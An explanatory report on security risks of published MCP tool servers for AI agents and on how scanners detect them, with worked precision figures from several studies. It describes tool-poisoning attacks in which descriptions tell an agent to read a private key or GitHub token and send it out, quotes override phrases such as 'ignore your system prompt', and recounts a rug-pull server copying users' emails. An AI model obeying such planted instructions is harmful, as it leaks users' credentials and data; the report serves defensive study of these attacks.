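# Security scanning and third-party certification of published tool servers for AI agents

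## What is a published tool server, and what can go wrong when an agent uses one?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, such as by opening files, querying databases or sending email. It gets these abilities from tool servers, which are programs that offer functions for the model to call. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that the major model providers have since adopted. Anyone can write a tool server and publish it for others to install. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports an August 2026 census of the official MCP registry, the standard's public catalogue. The census found 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions among them, the oldest from September 2025.

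A server from this catalogue can use the user's credentials, network access and files. Older package collections added safeguards such as digital signatures and automated malware review over a decade, but Kraishan notes that the MCP ecosystem still largely lacks them. Scanners, security scores and certificates are attempts to fill that gap. How useful they can be depends on what a server can access and which of its parts an outsider can examine.

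### From publication to the first tool call

An agent's use of a tool involves three pieces of software: a host, a client and a server. The host is the user's application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs the conversation with the model and controls which servers are connected. Inside the host, each client manages the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. The server supplies the tools. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the host keeps the history and passes on only what a call needs.

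Notebox is an invented server that keeps notes for its user. Its developer, an honest hobbyist, gives it two tools. `save_note` stores a piece of text, and `read_file` opens a document on the user's computer so that the model can summarise it in a note.

To publish Notebox, the developer uploads the code to npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. The developer then logs in to the registry, for instance with an account at the code-hosting site GitHub, and submits a short metadata file. The registry hosts only this metadata, not the code, according to the Model Context Protocol's publishing guide. If the developer logs in with GitHub, the server's name must begin with the account's name. The server's name must also appear inside the npm package. These requirements tie the listing to an account and a package, but they don't check what the code does.

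To install Notebox, a user adds a few lines to the host's configuration file. In the Model Context Protocol guide to installing a very similar file-management server, these lines contain a command that downloads and runs the package, a flag that confirms the installation automatically, the package's name, and the folders that the server may use. The next time the host starts, it runs the command, which starts the server as a process under the user's own account. According to the guide, the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually".

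The list of folders limits what the program can open only if the program's own code enforces it. The same is true of Roots, a feature that lets a host specify which folders a server should stay within. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) explains that the protocol's maintainers, who are retiring Roots, regard it as information for the server and not as access control. Unless the user or the host isolates Notebox in some way, it can open the tax returns as well as the notes.

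The client then sends Notebox a `tools/list` request to get a list of its tools. For each tool, Notebox returns a definition containing a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of its expected inputs. The host places these definitions in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. Some hosts load every definition at the start of a conversation. Others let the model search for tools and load only the definitions a task requires. In one example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, this reduces the definitions from about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 2,000.

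Suppose the user asks for a summary of a rental contract. The model reads the two descriptions, picks `read_file` and writes out a call with the contract's location. The host may then ask the user to confirm. The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The client then sends the call, Notebox's code runs, and the contents of the contract go back into the model's context. Since the July 2026 revision of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these exchanges need no opening handshake because each request carries its own protocol version and client identity. Hosts can also keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server specifies.

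Notebox affects its user through text that the model reads and code that the computer runs. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the tool's description is unconstrained prose. The protocol does not validate the description, but the model relies on it to decide whether and when to use the tool.

A malicious server's code can do harm without any involvement from the model. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) covers servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware on Windows before the agent's first tool call. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), a summary of research by the security firm Apiiro, adds that the harm began as soon as the host started the server, so tool confirmation prompts gave no protection. Among the programs the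 servers installed was a clipboard hijacker, which replaces a wallet address the user has copied with the thief's. Apiiro found that the hijacker's wallets had received about $49,900 since February.

### Local and remote servers

Notebox, as described so far, is a local server. The host launches it on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it there. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host reaches it over the internet. The user enters its address and installs nothing. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry accepts remote servers without a package if their address is publicly reachable. In Kraishan's census, 73.1% of version records declared a package and 35.9% declared a remote address, so at least 9% declared both.

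A local server is much easier to check than a remote one. Its package is a set of files that a person or a program can read before running it. Reading may not settle whether the server is safe, since the code can be obscure or can fetch more code later. In Apiiro's test, one of the fake exchange servers downloaded an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after launch. With a remote server, an outsider sees only the tool list and the answers to the calls they make. The developer may also publish source code, but an outsider cannot tell whether the server is running it. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry, and left the rest out of the security measurements instead of counting them as clean.

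One advantage of remote servers is that they cannot open files on the user's disk by themselves. A remote Notebox would receive what the model sent it, plus access to any online account the user had linked. That may be less than a local server can reach, though it may not be for someone who keeps everything in one cloud account.

### Malicious and vulnerable servers

A malicious server has a publisher who intends harm, while a vulnerable server has an honest publisher but contains a mistake that a third party can exploit. Suppose that Notebox passes file names to the computer's command line without checking them. A stranger could then email the user a document containing text that causes the model to open a file with a command hidden in its name, and the computer would run the command. A malicious version of Notebox could send every note to its publisher even if its code had no mistakes and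 no stranger was involved.

Research on tool servers tends to concentrate on either malicious servers or accidental weaknesses, and figures for one can't be used to estimate the other. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker controls the server's code and documentation, while the user, host and model are not malicious. It sorts the possible attacks into twelve categories. Kraishan's census mostly found weaknesses that an honest developer could have left by accident. The most common was network access without authentication, which the scanner reported for 9.57% of the servers it examined.

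Whether a problem is accidental or deliberate also affects how hard it is to find and what happens afterwards. An honest developer has no reason to hide a mistake and will often fix it when told. Malicious publishers want to disguise the harmful part, and they can run the public scanners on it before release. Registries may also treat the two cases differently. Under its moderation policy, the official Model Context Protocol registry does not remove servers merely because they have security vulnerabilities. However, intent is not always clear from the code, since a developer might request far more access than a tool needs either to prepare for theft or out of laziness.

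### Four common problems

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or other metadata. For example, the description of `save_note` could contain an instruction to copy the user's passwords into every note. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack and demonstrated it in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private login key and pass it in an extra input called "sidenote". Cursor's agent complied, and the confirmation window did not show the key. In a second experiment, the adding tool's description changed how the agent used a different, trusted server, so that all the user's emails went to the attacker.

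A server has excessive permissions when it requests more access than its job requires. Notebox needs access to a folder of notes and perhaps a folder of documents, and a configuration that opens the whole disk makes any later mistake much more damaging. Zhao and colleagues describe a launch command that appears to confine a server to a container (an isolated environment) but connects the computer's entire file system to it.

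A server has a vulnerable dependency when it relies on someone else's code that contains a security flaw. If Notebox uses a library to read PDF files and the library has a security hole, Notebox has it too, however careful its developer was. Shen and colleagues cite a flaw in mcp-remote, a package on the client's side of the connection. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by supplying a crafted login address, and it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments.

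In a rug pull, the publisher makes a harmful change after users have approved the server. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email. Koi Security, which exposed the attack, says the package worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports that the case has been described as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

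Some users of postmark-mcp may have received the bad version without doing anything. Zhao and colleagues point out that many configurations make the host fetch the newest package at each launch. A remote server doesn't even require a download, because the publisher can change the program at any time without touching the user's machine. An approval or scan therefore applies only to the server as it was when it was checked.

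### Agent skills

Some of the best measurements are of agent skills, not tool servers. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in a company's expense forms. Strangers publish both skills and servers, the model reads text from both, and both can include code that runs with the user's access. A skill can also list the MCP servers it needs.

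Evidence about skills applies only partly to tool servers. A skill exists to instruct the model, so a scanner has to separate bad instructions from good ones, whereas a command to the model in a tool description is already somewhat suspicious. A scanner can also read a skill's files, but it can't see a remote server's code, and the server can later return a different list of tools. Results on skills are most informative about hidden instructions and bundled scripts, which occur in both skills and tool servers.

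### How to count right and wrong alarms

A scanner is a program that inspects servers and raises an alarm, or finding, where it detects a likely problem. Three proportions describe how well it does. Imagine 1,000 servers, of which 20 are harmful, and a scanner that raises at most one alarm per server:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful servers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless servers | 35 | 945 | 980 |
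| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real problems (15 of 50, or 30%). Recall is the share of real problems that the scanner finds (15 of 20, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless servers that the scanner flags (35 of 980, or about 3.6%).

The scanner's maker could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 4%, yet seven in ten of its alarms would be wrong, because harmful servers are so rare here that even a small fraction of the harmless ones outnumbers them. On a test set in which 500 of the 1,000 servers are harmful, the same scanner would catch 375 of them and wrongly flag about 18 others, for a precision of about 95%. Precision measured on a test set full of attacks therefore gives little idea of precision in a registry where attacks are uncommon.

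Recall is harder to measure than precision. Checking a sample of the alarms by hand is enough to estimate precision, but calculating recall requires knowing about the five harmful servers the scanner missed, and nobody has that information for a whole registry. Kraishan therefore reports how often the census's scanner was right when it raised an alarm, and treats its recall across the full population as unidentifiable from the data.

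## How does a scanner inspect a tool server?

A scanner works with material that exists before an agent calls any tool: the host's configuration file, the tool definitions, the source code, and the list of packages the code needs. A thorough scan of Notebox, the invented note-taking server, would take seven steps. It would get the tool list, match the descriptions against text patterns, use a language model to assess them, trace input through the code, look up the dependencies, infer permissions, and store a record for later comparison. Most real scanners perform only some of these steps.

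### Getting the tool list

The scan starts with the host's configuration file, which lists the launch command for each local server and the address of each remote one. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, looks for these files where 13 AI applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, usually store them.

The configuration file does not contain the tool descriptions, so Agent Scan starts Notebox with the launch command and requests its tool list, as a host would. The scan therefore runs Notebox before the user knows whether it is safe. Snyk warns users about this and advises them to scan unfamiliar servers in a disposable environment. In an interactive scan, Agent Scan also shows each launch command and runs it only if the user consents. The fake exchange servers that Apiiro investigated installed malware at launch, so scanning them on an ordinary laptop could have infected it.

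A scanner can inspect a server without starting it, but each method has limits. For the registry census, Kraishan recovered tool definitions from source code without running any servers. This produced 69,027 tool declarations from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories, so the scanner had no descriptions to check for the other two thirds. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can read a saved copy of a tool list, but someone must first obtain that copy. Snyk's product for large organisations matches each local server against a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed, according to its documentation, *Agent Supply Chain Security*. A hobbyist's project like Notebox might not be in the catalogue and would then get no risk assessment.

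The typical mistake at this step is to read a failed scan as a clean one. A server may crash on launch, or a remote server may require a login that the scanner lacks. Either way, the scanner reports no findings because it had nothing to examine. Snyk's enterprise product marks such cases "Discovery only" to distinguish them from completed scans.

### Reading the descriptions

Suppose Notebox describes `read_file` as "Opens a document from the file system. Important: give the full path." The scanner compares this text with a list of patterns and reports any that match. Some scanners use regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Others use YARA, a rule format that malware analysts developed to recognise files by the strings they contain.

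Simple patterns are fast and easy to check, but they ignore context. A rule that looks for "system" to catch phrases like "ignore your system prompt" also flags "file system". The second sentence of Notebox's description would be flagged too. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, which lists the scanner mcp-scan's alarms, includes a warning for words such as "ignore", "crucial" and "important".

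Kraishan reduced such false alarms with guards, conditions that cancel a match in a known harmless context. For instance, a description that tells the model never to treat some text as an instruction resembles an attack but should not set off the poisoning patterns. Guards do not help with attacks that the patterns miss. An attacker can ask the model to "include the key file for verification" and avoid every word on the list.

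A model judge is meant to catch that sort of rewording. The scanner gives a language model the tool's definition and instructions about what counts as suspicious, and the model returns a verdict. Cisco argues that scanning only code misses threats in definitions and metadata, and that finding these threats requires some sense of how a model will interpret that text.

Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025) uses a server for looking up JavaScript packages as an example. The description of its search tool tells the agent to open a settings file, take out the user's GitHub access token and send it to a web address, supposedly to log in and get better results. This is suspicious because a package search doesn't need a GitHub token. Few of the words are suspicious by themselves, since developers often write about tokens and logins. Snyk's scanner flagged the description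 as a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to take control of the model. This one was fairly easy to detect because the attack was inside a tag named "important" and included the words "YOU MUST" in capitals.

A judge typically errs by mistaking ordinary documentation for an attack. Invariant Labs treats a description as a serious issue if it contains instructions that interfere with the agent's course of action. But Notebox's developer might write "always read the document before saving a summary of it", which is both an instruction to the agent and sensible advice. Because the judge reads the description, an attacker can also include text aimed at the judge.

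Running a model on every description takes more computation than matching patterns, so a scanner can start with pattern matching. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats and defences, describes a similarly named system, MCP-Guard, that checks text patterns first, then runs a smaller neural network trained on MCP attacks, and uses a language model when the network's result is uncertain.

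### Reading the code and its dependencies

Snyk's example server has a second tool, which returns information about a named package. Its description is harmless, but its code inserts the package name into a command and runs it on the computer's command line without checking it, as the vulnerable version of Notebox does with file names. The search tool with the poisoned description handles its input more safely, by passing it as a separate argument. A scanner that read only the descriptions would flag the search tool but miss the vulnerability in the package tool.

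A scanner can find such a hole by tracing input through the source code. In the vulnerable version of Notebox, the model supplies a file name to `read_file`. The function joins that name to the name of a program that converts PDF files, and passes the combined text to the command line. The scanner follows the file name from where it enters the code to the dangerous call, and reports the route if nothing along the way checks or cleans the name. Wang and colleagues say that server developers pass raw input to functions such as `eval`, `exec` and `os.system`, which can run text as code or commands.

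A scanner can also search for dangerous calls with text patterns, but pattern matching cannot follow a value from one part of the program to another. It may therefore flag a command that the developer wrote out in full and that no outsider can change. Kraishan recommends using pattern matches for command injection only as a first filter, then tracing the data before a person reviews them.

Tracing is much less useful against the malicious version of Notebox, which sends every note to its publisher, because the text of the note never reaches the command line. Cisco's scanner has a mode for this, called behavioural scanning, which combines source code analysis with a language model that checks whether the code matches what the tool is supposed to do. For example, a tool that "saves a piece of text" should not need to contact an unknown web address. According to Cisco, this mode is for servers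 whose source code is available, and users must rely on the other methods otherwise.

Checking dependencies is the easiest part of the inspection to automate. The scanner takes the list of packages and versions that Notebox uses and checks it against a database of known vulnerabilities. For Python projects, the program pip-audit does this with the Python Packaging Advisory Database, as Real Python's *Snyk AI* explains. Notebox is a JavaScript program, so its scanner would need a database that covers npm.

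A database entry is usually right about the library but may be irrelevant to the server. If the flaw in Notebox's PDF library affects only form filling, and Notebox only extracts text, the warning is of little use. The lookup also finds only flaws that someone has reported. It would not have flagged postmark-mcp before the harmful line was discovered, because that line was in the package's own code and no database had an entry for it yet.

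### Inferring permissions and recording changes

Notebox's tool list describes what each tool does, and the scanner has to infer from these descriptions what the tool could be used for. Invariant Labs sorts tools into four kinds. Some bring in content that a stranger may have written, some expose private data, some can send information out, and some can do irreversible damage. One tool can belong to several kinds. For example, `read_file` exposes private data, and it also brings in a stranger's content if the user opens a document that came by email.

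The scanner then looks for dangerous combinations of tools, which Invariant Labs calls toxic flows. If the user also installs a server that can send email, instructions in a stranger's document could lead the agent to read the user's tax return and email it to an outside address. The two servers together make this theft possible, even though neither has a bug and both developers are honest.

Such an alarm describes what an attacker could do with the tools, but people can easily misread it as evidence of wrongdoing. Many useful assistants will set it off. For example, an agent that reads its user's mail and files and sends replies has all the capabilities needed to leak data, because its job requires them. The alarm is most useful to someone who can separate the tools or require confirmation before a message goes out.

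In the last step, the scanner stores a hash of each tool description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one. At the next scan, the scanner computes the hashes again and reports any difference. Invariant Labs lists a changed description as a warning of a possible rug pull.

When a scanner compares hashes of tool descriptions, a corrected spelling mistake triggers the same warning as a new malicious instruction, so someone has to look at what changed. The first scan has no earlier hash to compare with. The hash also doesn't cover the code, so the publisher of postmark-mcp could add a line that copied every email without changing any tool description. To detect that, the scanner would need a hash of the whole package, which it cannot get for a remote server.

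### The rule set of the registry census

Kraishan's census uses 31 text patterns, grouped into eight classes. Each class has a severity, which determines its weight in a server's score.

| Class | Weight | Patterns | What the patterns look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 5 | 4 | Orders to the model to override earlier instructions, hide its actions or read credential files |
| Token passthrough | 5 | 5 | A caller's credential that the server forwards to another service |
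| Command or code injection | 5 | 5 | Input that may reach a command line or run as code |
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 5 | 4 | Disabled login, or a server open to every network or website |
| Ambient authority | 3 | 4 | Access broader than the tool needs |
| Insecure secret handling | 3 | 3 | Badly protected passwords and keys |
| Unvalidated outbound fetch | 3 | 3 | Requests to web addresses that the server has not checked |
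| Unpinned or unverified dependency | 1 | 3 | Packages without a fixed version |

The poisoning patterns apply to tool descriptions, the dependency patterns to package lists and the remaining 24 to source code. Unlike the lookup in a vulnerability database, the dependency patterns only check whether the developer has pinned each package to a specific version. If Notebox accepts any version of its PDF library, a user may install a different version tomorrow from the one a scanner looks up today.

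The severity score adds up the weights of the classes in which a server has at least one finding:

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> × **1**[*k*<sub>c</sub> > 0]

Here *w*<sub>c</sub> is the weight of class *c* and *k*<sub>c</sub> is the number of findings in it. The term in bold equals 1 if the class has any findings and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the scanner finds two places where Notebox passes a file name to the command line, one setting that grants access to the whole disk, and one package without a fixed version. The score is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, out of a possible 30. The second injection finding adds nothing, so fixing only one of the two injection flaws would leave the score at 9.

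The formula measures how many kinds of problem a server seems to have, which can differ a lot from how dangerous it is. A malicious server whose only finding is a poisoned description scores 5, which is better than the score for Notebox, which is carelessly written but not malicious. False alarms also count in full. If both injection findings were wrong, Notebox's correct score would be 4. Most alarms of that class in the census were wrong.

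The census also fetched no more than 40 files per repository, with at most 200 kilobytes per file, and gave priority to the files that start the server and handle tool calls. It skipped folders of tests and demonstrations. These limits make sense for a survey of thousands of mostly small servers. They would be risky in a public scanner used to decide which servers to admit, because a malicious publisher could put harmful code in a skipped folder. The census also took its code from GitHub, whereas Notebox's users install a package from npm, and the code in the two places can differ.

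### How the named scanners work

Snyk Agent Scan was originally called mcp-scan and was made by Invariant Labs, whose purchase Snyk announced in June 2025, according to Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). The scanner reads tool descriptions, runs some checks on the user's computer, and sends the descriptions to Snyk's servers for the remaining checks. It also scans agent skills, and *Agent Scan*, a profile of the product by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that Snyk combines language-model judges with fixed rules to do this.

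Two generations of Agent Scan are in use. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of Snyk's newer documentation on the website of an AI chat application, explains that versions 0.5.x report issue codes like those of mcp-scan and that Snyk plans to retire them. Versions 0.6 and later report scored risks, such as exposure to private data or destructive capabilities. Users should interpret the two kinds of output differently, because an issue code marks a suspected problem, while many of the scored risks describe what a tool can do.

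Snyk's enterprise product uses similar categories, scoring each server from 0 to 1,000 on five risks: manipulative words, prompt injection, untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. By default, a score of 600 or more raises an issue for the security team. Only the first two risks concern signs of manipulation. A well-written payroll server could score high on private data because payroll data is private.

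Cisco's scanner can check tool descriptions with three methods, together or separately. The first is a set of YARA rules, and users can add their own. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents*, which reproduces an article about using Cisco's scanners with Amazon's cloud services, says that these rules catch known threats such as command injection and passwords in the code. The second is a model judge, and the third is Cisco AI Defense, a commercial service. The code scan is separate from these methods.

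AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, relies more on a language model. An AI agent reads the server's source code and looks for vulnerabilities, much as a human reviewer would, instead of following a fixed list of patterns. The agent can analyze unusual code that no pattern covers, but its findings are harder to reproduce because it may examine the code differently each time. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent, describe a platform with a web interface and plugins that also tests AI infrastructure and models' resistance to harmful requests. The tool directory SkillBench's *Cisco MCP Scanner* lists its version as 4.0.

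McpSafetyScanner is mainly of historical interest. *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) presented it as the first tool to use AI agents to assess any MCP server. A "hacker" agent retrieves the server's tools and generates ways to abuse them. An "auditor" agent searches the web, research papers and a technology forum for similar vulnerabilities and remedies. A "supervisor" agent combines the results in a report. The process took less than a minute on a laptop.

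In Radosevich and Halloran's test, the scanner correctly identified the attacks they had already carried out with the same servers. For example, it reported that an agent with access to the file system could add an attacker's key to the list of keys that unlock the computer. Practically any server that can write files anywhere on the disk poses this danger, so the test does not show that the scanner can tell a malicious file server from a legitimate one.

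### Accounts, data sharing and upkeep

Agent Scan requires a Snyk account and sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk. Newer versions also send server configurations, after removing passwords and other secrets. This may not matter for a public server like Notebox, but it matters more for a company whose private tool descriptions reveal how its internal systems work. In *Agent Scan* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks advises teams to consider this data sharing before they adopt the scanner, and to measure its false alarms in their own environment.

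Cisco's scanner gives users more choice. Its package page, *A tool to scan MCP servers and tools for security findings*, lists the API keys for a language model and for the commercial service as optional, and the YARA rules work without either. A company that wants to keep its tool descriptions private can use the rules alone, but it loses the methods that consider meaning.

When a program automatically scans every new version of a project, nobody is present to approve each command that starts a server. Agent Scan therefore has an option, with "dangerously" in its name, that skips the consent prompt. Snyk recommends it only for servers whose commands someone has already checked. Snyk also warns that the format of the scanner's output may change without notice, so companies that build their own checks on that output may have to fix them after an update. Snyk treats large-scale scanning through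 the standard service as abuse and asks registries and researchers to arrange separate access.

### Which attacks the scanners are placed to catch

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assesses 13 defences against 49 attacks on MCP systems. It counts an attack as covered if a defence's design could allow it to detect, block or limit that attack. The study did not run the defences, so coverage means only that a defence could plausibly help.

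Four of the 13 defences are purely static scanners: mcp-scan, Cisco's scanner, MCPScan.ai and MCP-Shield. All four cover tool poisoning, as do seven of the other defences. None covers attacks on the connection itself, such as a stranger intercepting the messages between a client and a remote server. This is unsurprising, since they examine descriptions and configurations before use, but it means that several scanners of the same type can leave the same gap.

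The analysis is less reliable for ranking the tools. According to its summary, mcp-scan covers 83% of the attacks on registries and the supply chain, and Cisco's scanner covers 17%. The summary lists ToolHive, a system for running servers under access controls, as covering 100% of these attacks, but the detailed table lists it as covering none. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also leave the source-code mode out of their description of Cisco's scanner. That mode could help against some of the attacks they list the scanner as not covering.

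Their broader argument does not depend on the percentages. They contend that developers have put many defences where tools are easiest to inspect, and fewer where a defence would have the information and authority to stop an attack. In their example, a rug pull, a registry can examine the server's metadata when the publisher submits it, but the harmful behaviour appears only when the tool runs, and by then the host is the component that can see it.

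## How often are a scanner's alarms right?

People who checked tool-server scanners' alarms by hand have judged anywhere from about 4% to 95% of the alarms to be real problems. The range is wide partly because some scanners are better than others, but also because their rules cover different problems and some checkers were stricter. When scanners flag servers as malicious, the share of correct alarms depends even more on how rare malicious servers are.

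### The census's hand-checked alarms

Kraishan measured the precision of the census's scanner using a sample of 414 items. Of these, 294 were alarms, 42 sampled from each of seven classes of problem, with at most one per server in each class. The other 120 were files in which the scanner had found nothing. A single rater labelled every item by hand against written rules, with the classes in shuffled order. An alarm counted as false if the rater couldn't tell from the code whether it was right.

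The rater judged 165 of the 294 alarms to be real, a pooled precision of 0.56. Precision varied greatly by class. The table's last two columns give the share of the 14,353 scanned servers with each problem, before and after correcting for false alarms.

| Class | Real alarms out of 42 | Precision | Observed share of servers | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | 39 | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
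| Token passthrough | 33 | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 30 | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Unvalidated outbound fetch | 30 | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure secret handling | 16 | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Ambient authority | 10 | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command or code injection | 7 | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The pooled figure weights every class of alarm equally, but exposure alarms far outnumber the others in the census. Weighting each class by the number of servers it flagged raises the figure to about 0.68, which is closer to what someone reading the raw results would find.

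Each class's figure is rough because it is based on only 42 alarms. The 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.31 for command injection and 0.81 to 0.98 for unpinned dependencies. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the true order of neighbouring classes could easily be different. Only one person labelled the sample, so there is no way to tell how much the results depend on that person's judgment.

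The table omits the scanner's eighth class, tool poisoning, because it raised no alarms, so Kraishan could not measure its precision. The absence of alarms still limits how common obvious poisoning can be, and Kraishan puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 0.027% of servers. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner had recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 repositories. The same formula gives about 0.09% if only those repositories count. Both limits apply only to poisoning that the scanner's patterns would recognise.

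### Why some rules are right more often than others

A scanner can detect an unpinned dependency from a single line of text, and hardly anything elsewhere in the program could make the alarm wrong. Token passthrough also follows a specific pattern, in which the code takes a credential from the caller and puts it in the authorization header of an outgoing request.

Whether a line allows command injection depends on what happens to a value before it reaches that line, which a text pattern cannot capture. A command that includes a file name from the model is dangerous unless an earlier function rejects every file name with unusual characters. The pattern matches the line in both cases, and 35 of the 42 injection alarms in the census's sample were wrong. Alarms for ambient authority have the same problem, since a setting that appears to grant access to everything may have no effect if another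 part of the program restricts it.

The most precise rule in the census detects unpinned dependencies, the least serious problem, with a weight of only 1 in the severity score. A user who trusted only the reliable alarms would learn mostly about version numbers and little about whether a stranger can run commands on the computer.

SpiderRating found a similarly wide range in its own scanner. *We scanned 15,000 MCP servers. Here's where our scanner breaks down* reports on 10,970 alarms that the company checked by hand, for tool servers and agent skills together. The rule for path traversal, in which a crafted file name escapes the intended folder, was right 76% of the time, and the command injection rule 32%. The rule for passwords written into the code was right only 2.7% of the time, mostly because it matched sample data in tutorials. The prompt injection rule was right 1.2% of the time,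 or in about two of 168 alarms. These are the company's own figures, but it had little reason to invent results this bad.

False alarms were also twice as common on security tools as on other projects. The source code of Cisco's scanner set off 145 false alarms and one real one, because a program that detects attacks has to contain descriptions of them.

A scanner can still precisely detect a problem that depends on how code uses a value if it examines that use. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, had a language model trace file paths from a tool's input to the code that opens the file, and assess any checks along the way. Some checks look sound but are easy to bypass. For example, if Notebox accepts any path that starts with "/notes", it will also open files in "/notes-private". On 297 hand-labelled findings, 95% of the method's verdicts that a check could be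 bypassed were correct.

That result comes from a narrow question and a sample in which about half of the 297 findings were real bypasses. The same method would have lower precision where real bypasses were scarcer. But the result shows that the census's 17% for command injection reflects the limits of text patterns, not of automated scanning in general.

### Correcting the census's totals

Once the precision of a class is known, a simple multiplication removes the expected false alarms from its total:

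corrected share = observed share × precision

The scanner reported unauthenticated exposure for 1,373 of 14,353 servers, or 9.57%. Multiplying by 0.71 to correct this figure gives about 6.8%. A similar correction reduces command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. Command injection appears more common than token passthrough in the raw results, but is only a third as common after correction.

The same method lowers the estimated share of servers with at least one high-severity problem from 11.14% to about 7.6%. Kraishan adds the corrected shares for exposure, token passthrough and command injection to get this figure. This counts a server twice if it has two of these problems, but that makes little difference because fewer than 2% of servers had findings in more than one class.

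The true figure could well be higher, for two reasons. First, the correction removes false alarms but does not add the problems the scanner missed. The rater found a real problem in 2 of the 120 files without alarms. Kraishan describes this rate as small, but the census fetched 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, the scanner overlooked a problem in roughly 4,000 files. Second, the correction applies the precision of a single alarm to a whole server. Flagged servers had about two alarms each on average, and a server is vulnerable if even one of them is real.

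An alarm in the census counted as "real" if the rater recognised a weakness in the code. Nobody ran the servers or tried to attack them. A server that accepts connections from every network counts as exposed even if its owner keeps it behind a firewall.

### What counts as a real problem

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports much higher precision than the census does for code flaws such as command injection. Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries and built a scanner around Semgrep, a code-analysis program. The scanner extracts each server's tools and checks whether Semgrep's alarms fall within the code that those tools run. It flagged 833 servers, about 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 servers in four registries from which it could extract tools. Some servers may appear in more than one registry.

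To check the alarms, they randomly picked 41 of the 377 flagged servers on the registry mcp.so and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%. They counted an alarm as correct if a tool's input went straight into a dangerous function without validation. By that standard, a tool whose purpose is to run the user's code would count as vulnerable.

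A much stricter standard produced a much lower figure. *Hunt Them All* describes a search of more than 19,000 server repositories that Oliveira and Fiser carried out for the security company Trend Micro. An agent running Google's Gemini model reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. They had told it not to flag every potential issue, but it did. They then asked the same model to criticise its results and remove the mistakes, which left just over 15,000. They gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438 (19%).

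Finally, the researchers examined the 438 themselves and confirmed 93 as exploitable. The last agent's precision was therefore 21%, and about 4% of the sampled alarms passed both steps. The share of real alarms could be higher than 4%, because nobody checked the 1,849 alarms that the agent discarded.

Most of the rejected alarms described real code that posed no additional danger. For instance, the agent reported that an attacker could use a flaw to write to a database when the server already let its users do that. In 17% of the 438 cases, it reported missing authentication, which Oliveira and Fiser had told it to ignore because most tool servers leave authentication to other software. Many alarms in the census's largest class would probably have failed this review, even though the census's rater accepted 71% of that class.

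A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the reviewers counted as a real problem. The looser standard suits developers, who can fix a doubtful line in minutes. A registry that blocks servers automatically needs a standard closer to Trend Micro's, because each false alarm removes a working server.

Oliveira and Fiser also estimate that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are exploitable, but they wrongly apply the 4%, which is a share of alarms, to the number of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 alarms they sampled from gives about 610 vulnerabilities, and some repositories may contain several of them.

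In a smaller test, most of the false alarms came from ordinary documentation and intended features. For *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran the pattern rules of Cisco's scanner on 33 local servers with 433 tools. The rules raised 27 alarms on 10 servers, and Cankurt judged 6 of the alarms to be genuine. Eight alarms reported prompt injection because a description included an instruction about which tool to call first, such as "You MUST call this function before". Ten flagged features that the servers advertised, such as taking screenshots in a browser. One of these ten reported script injection in a tool described as removing scripts.

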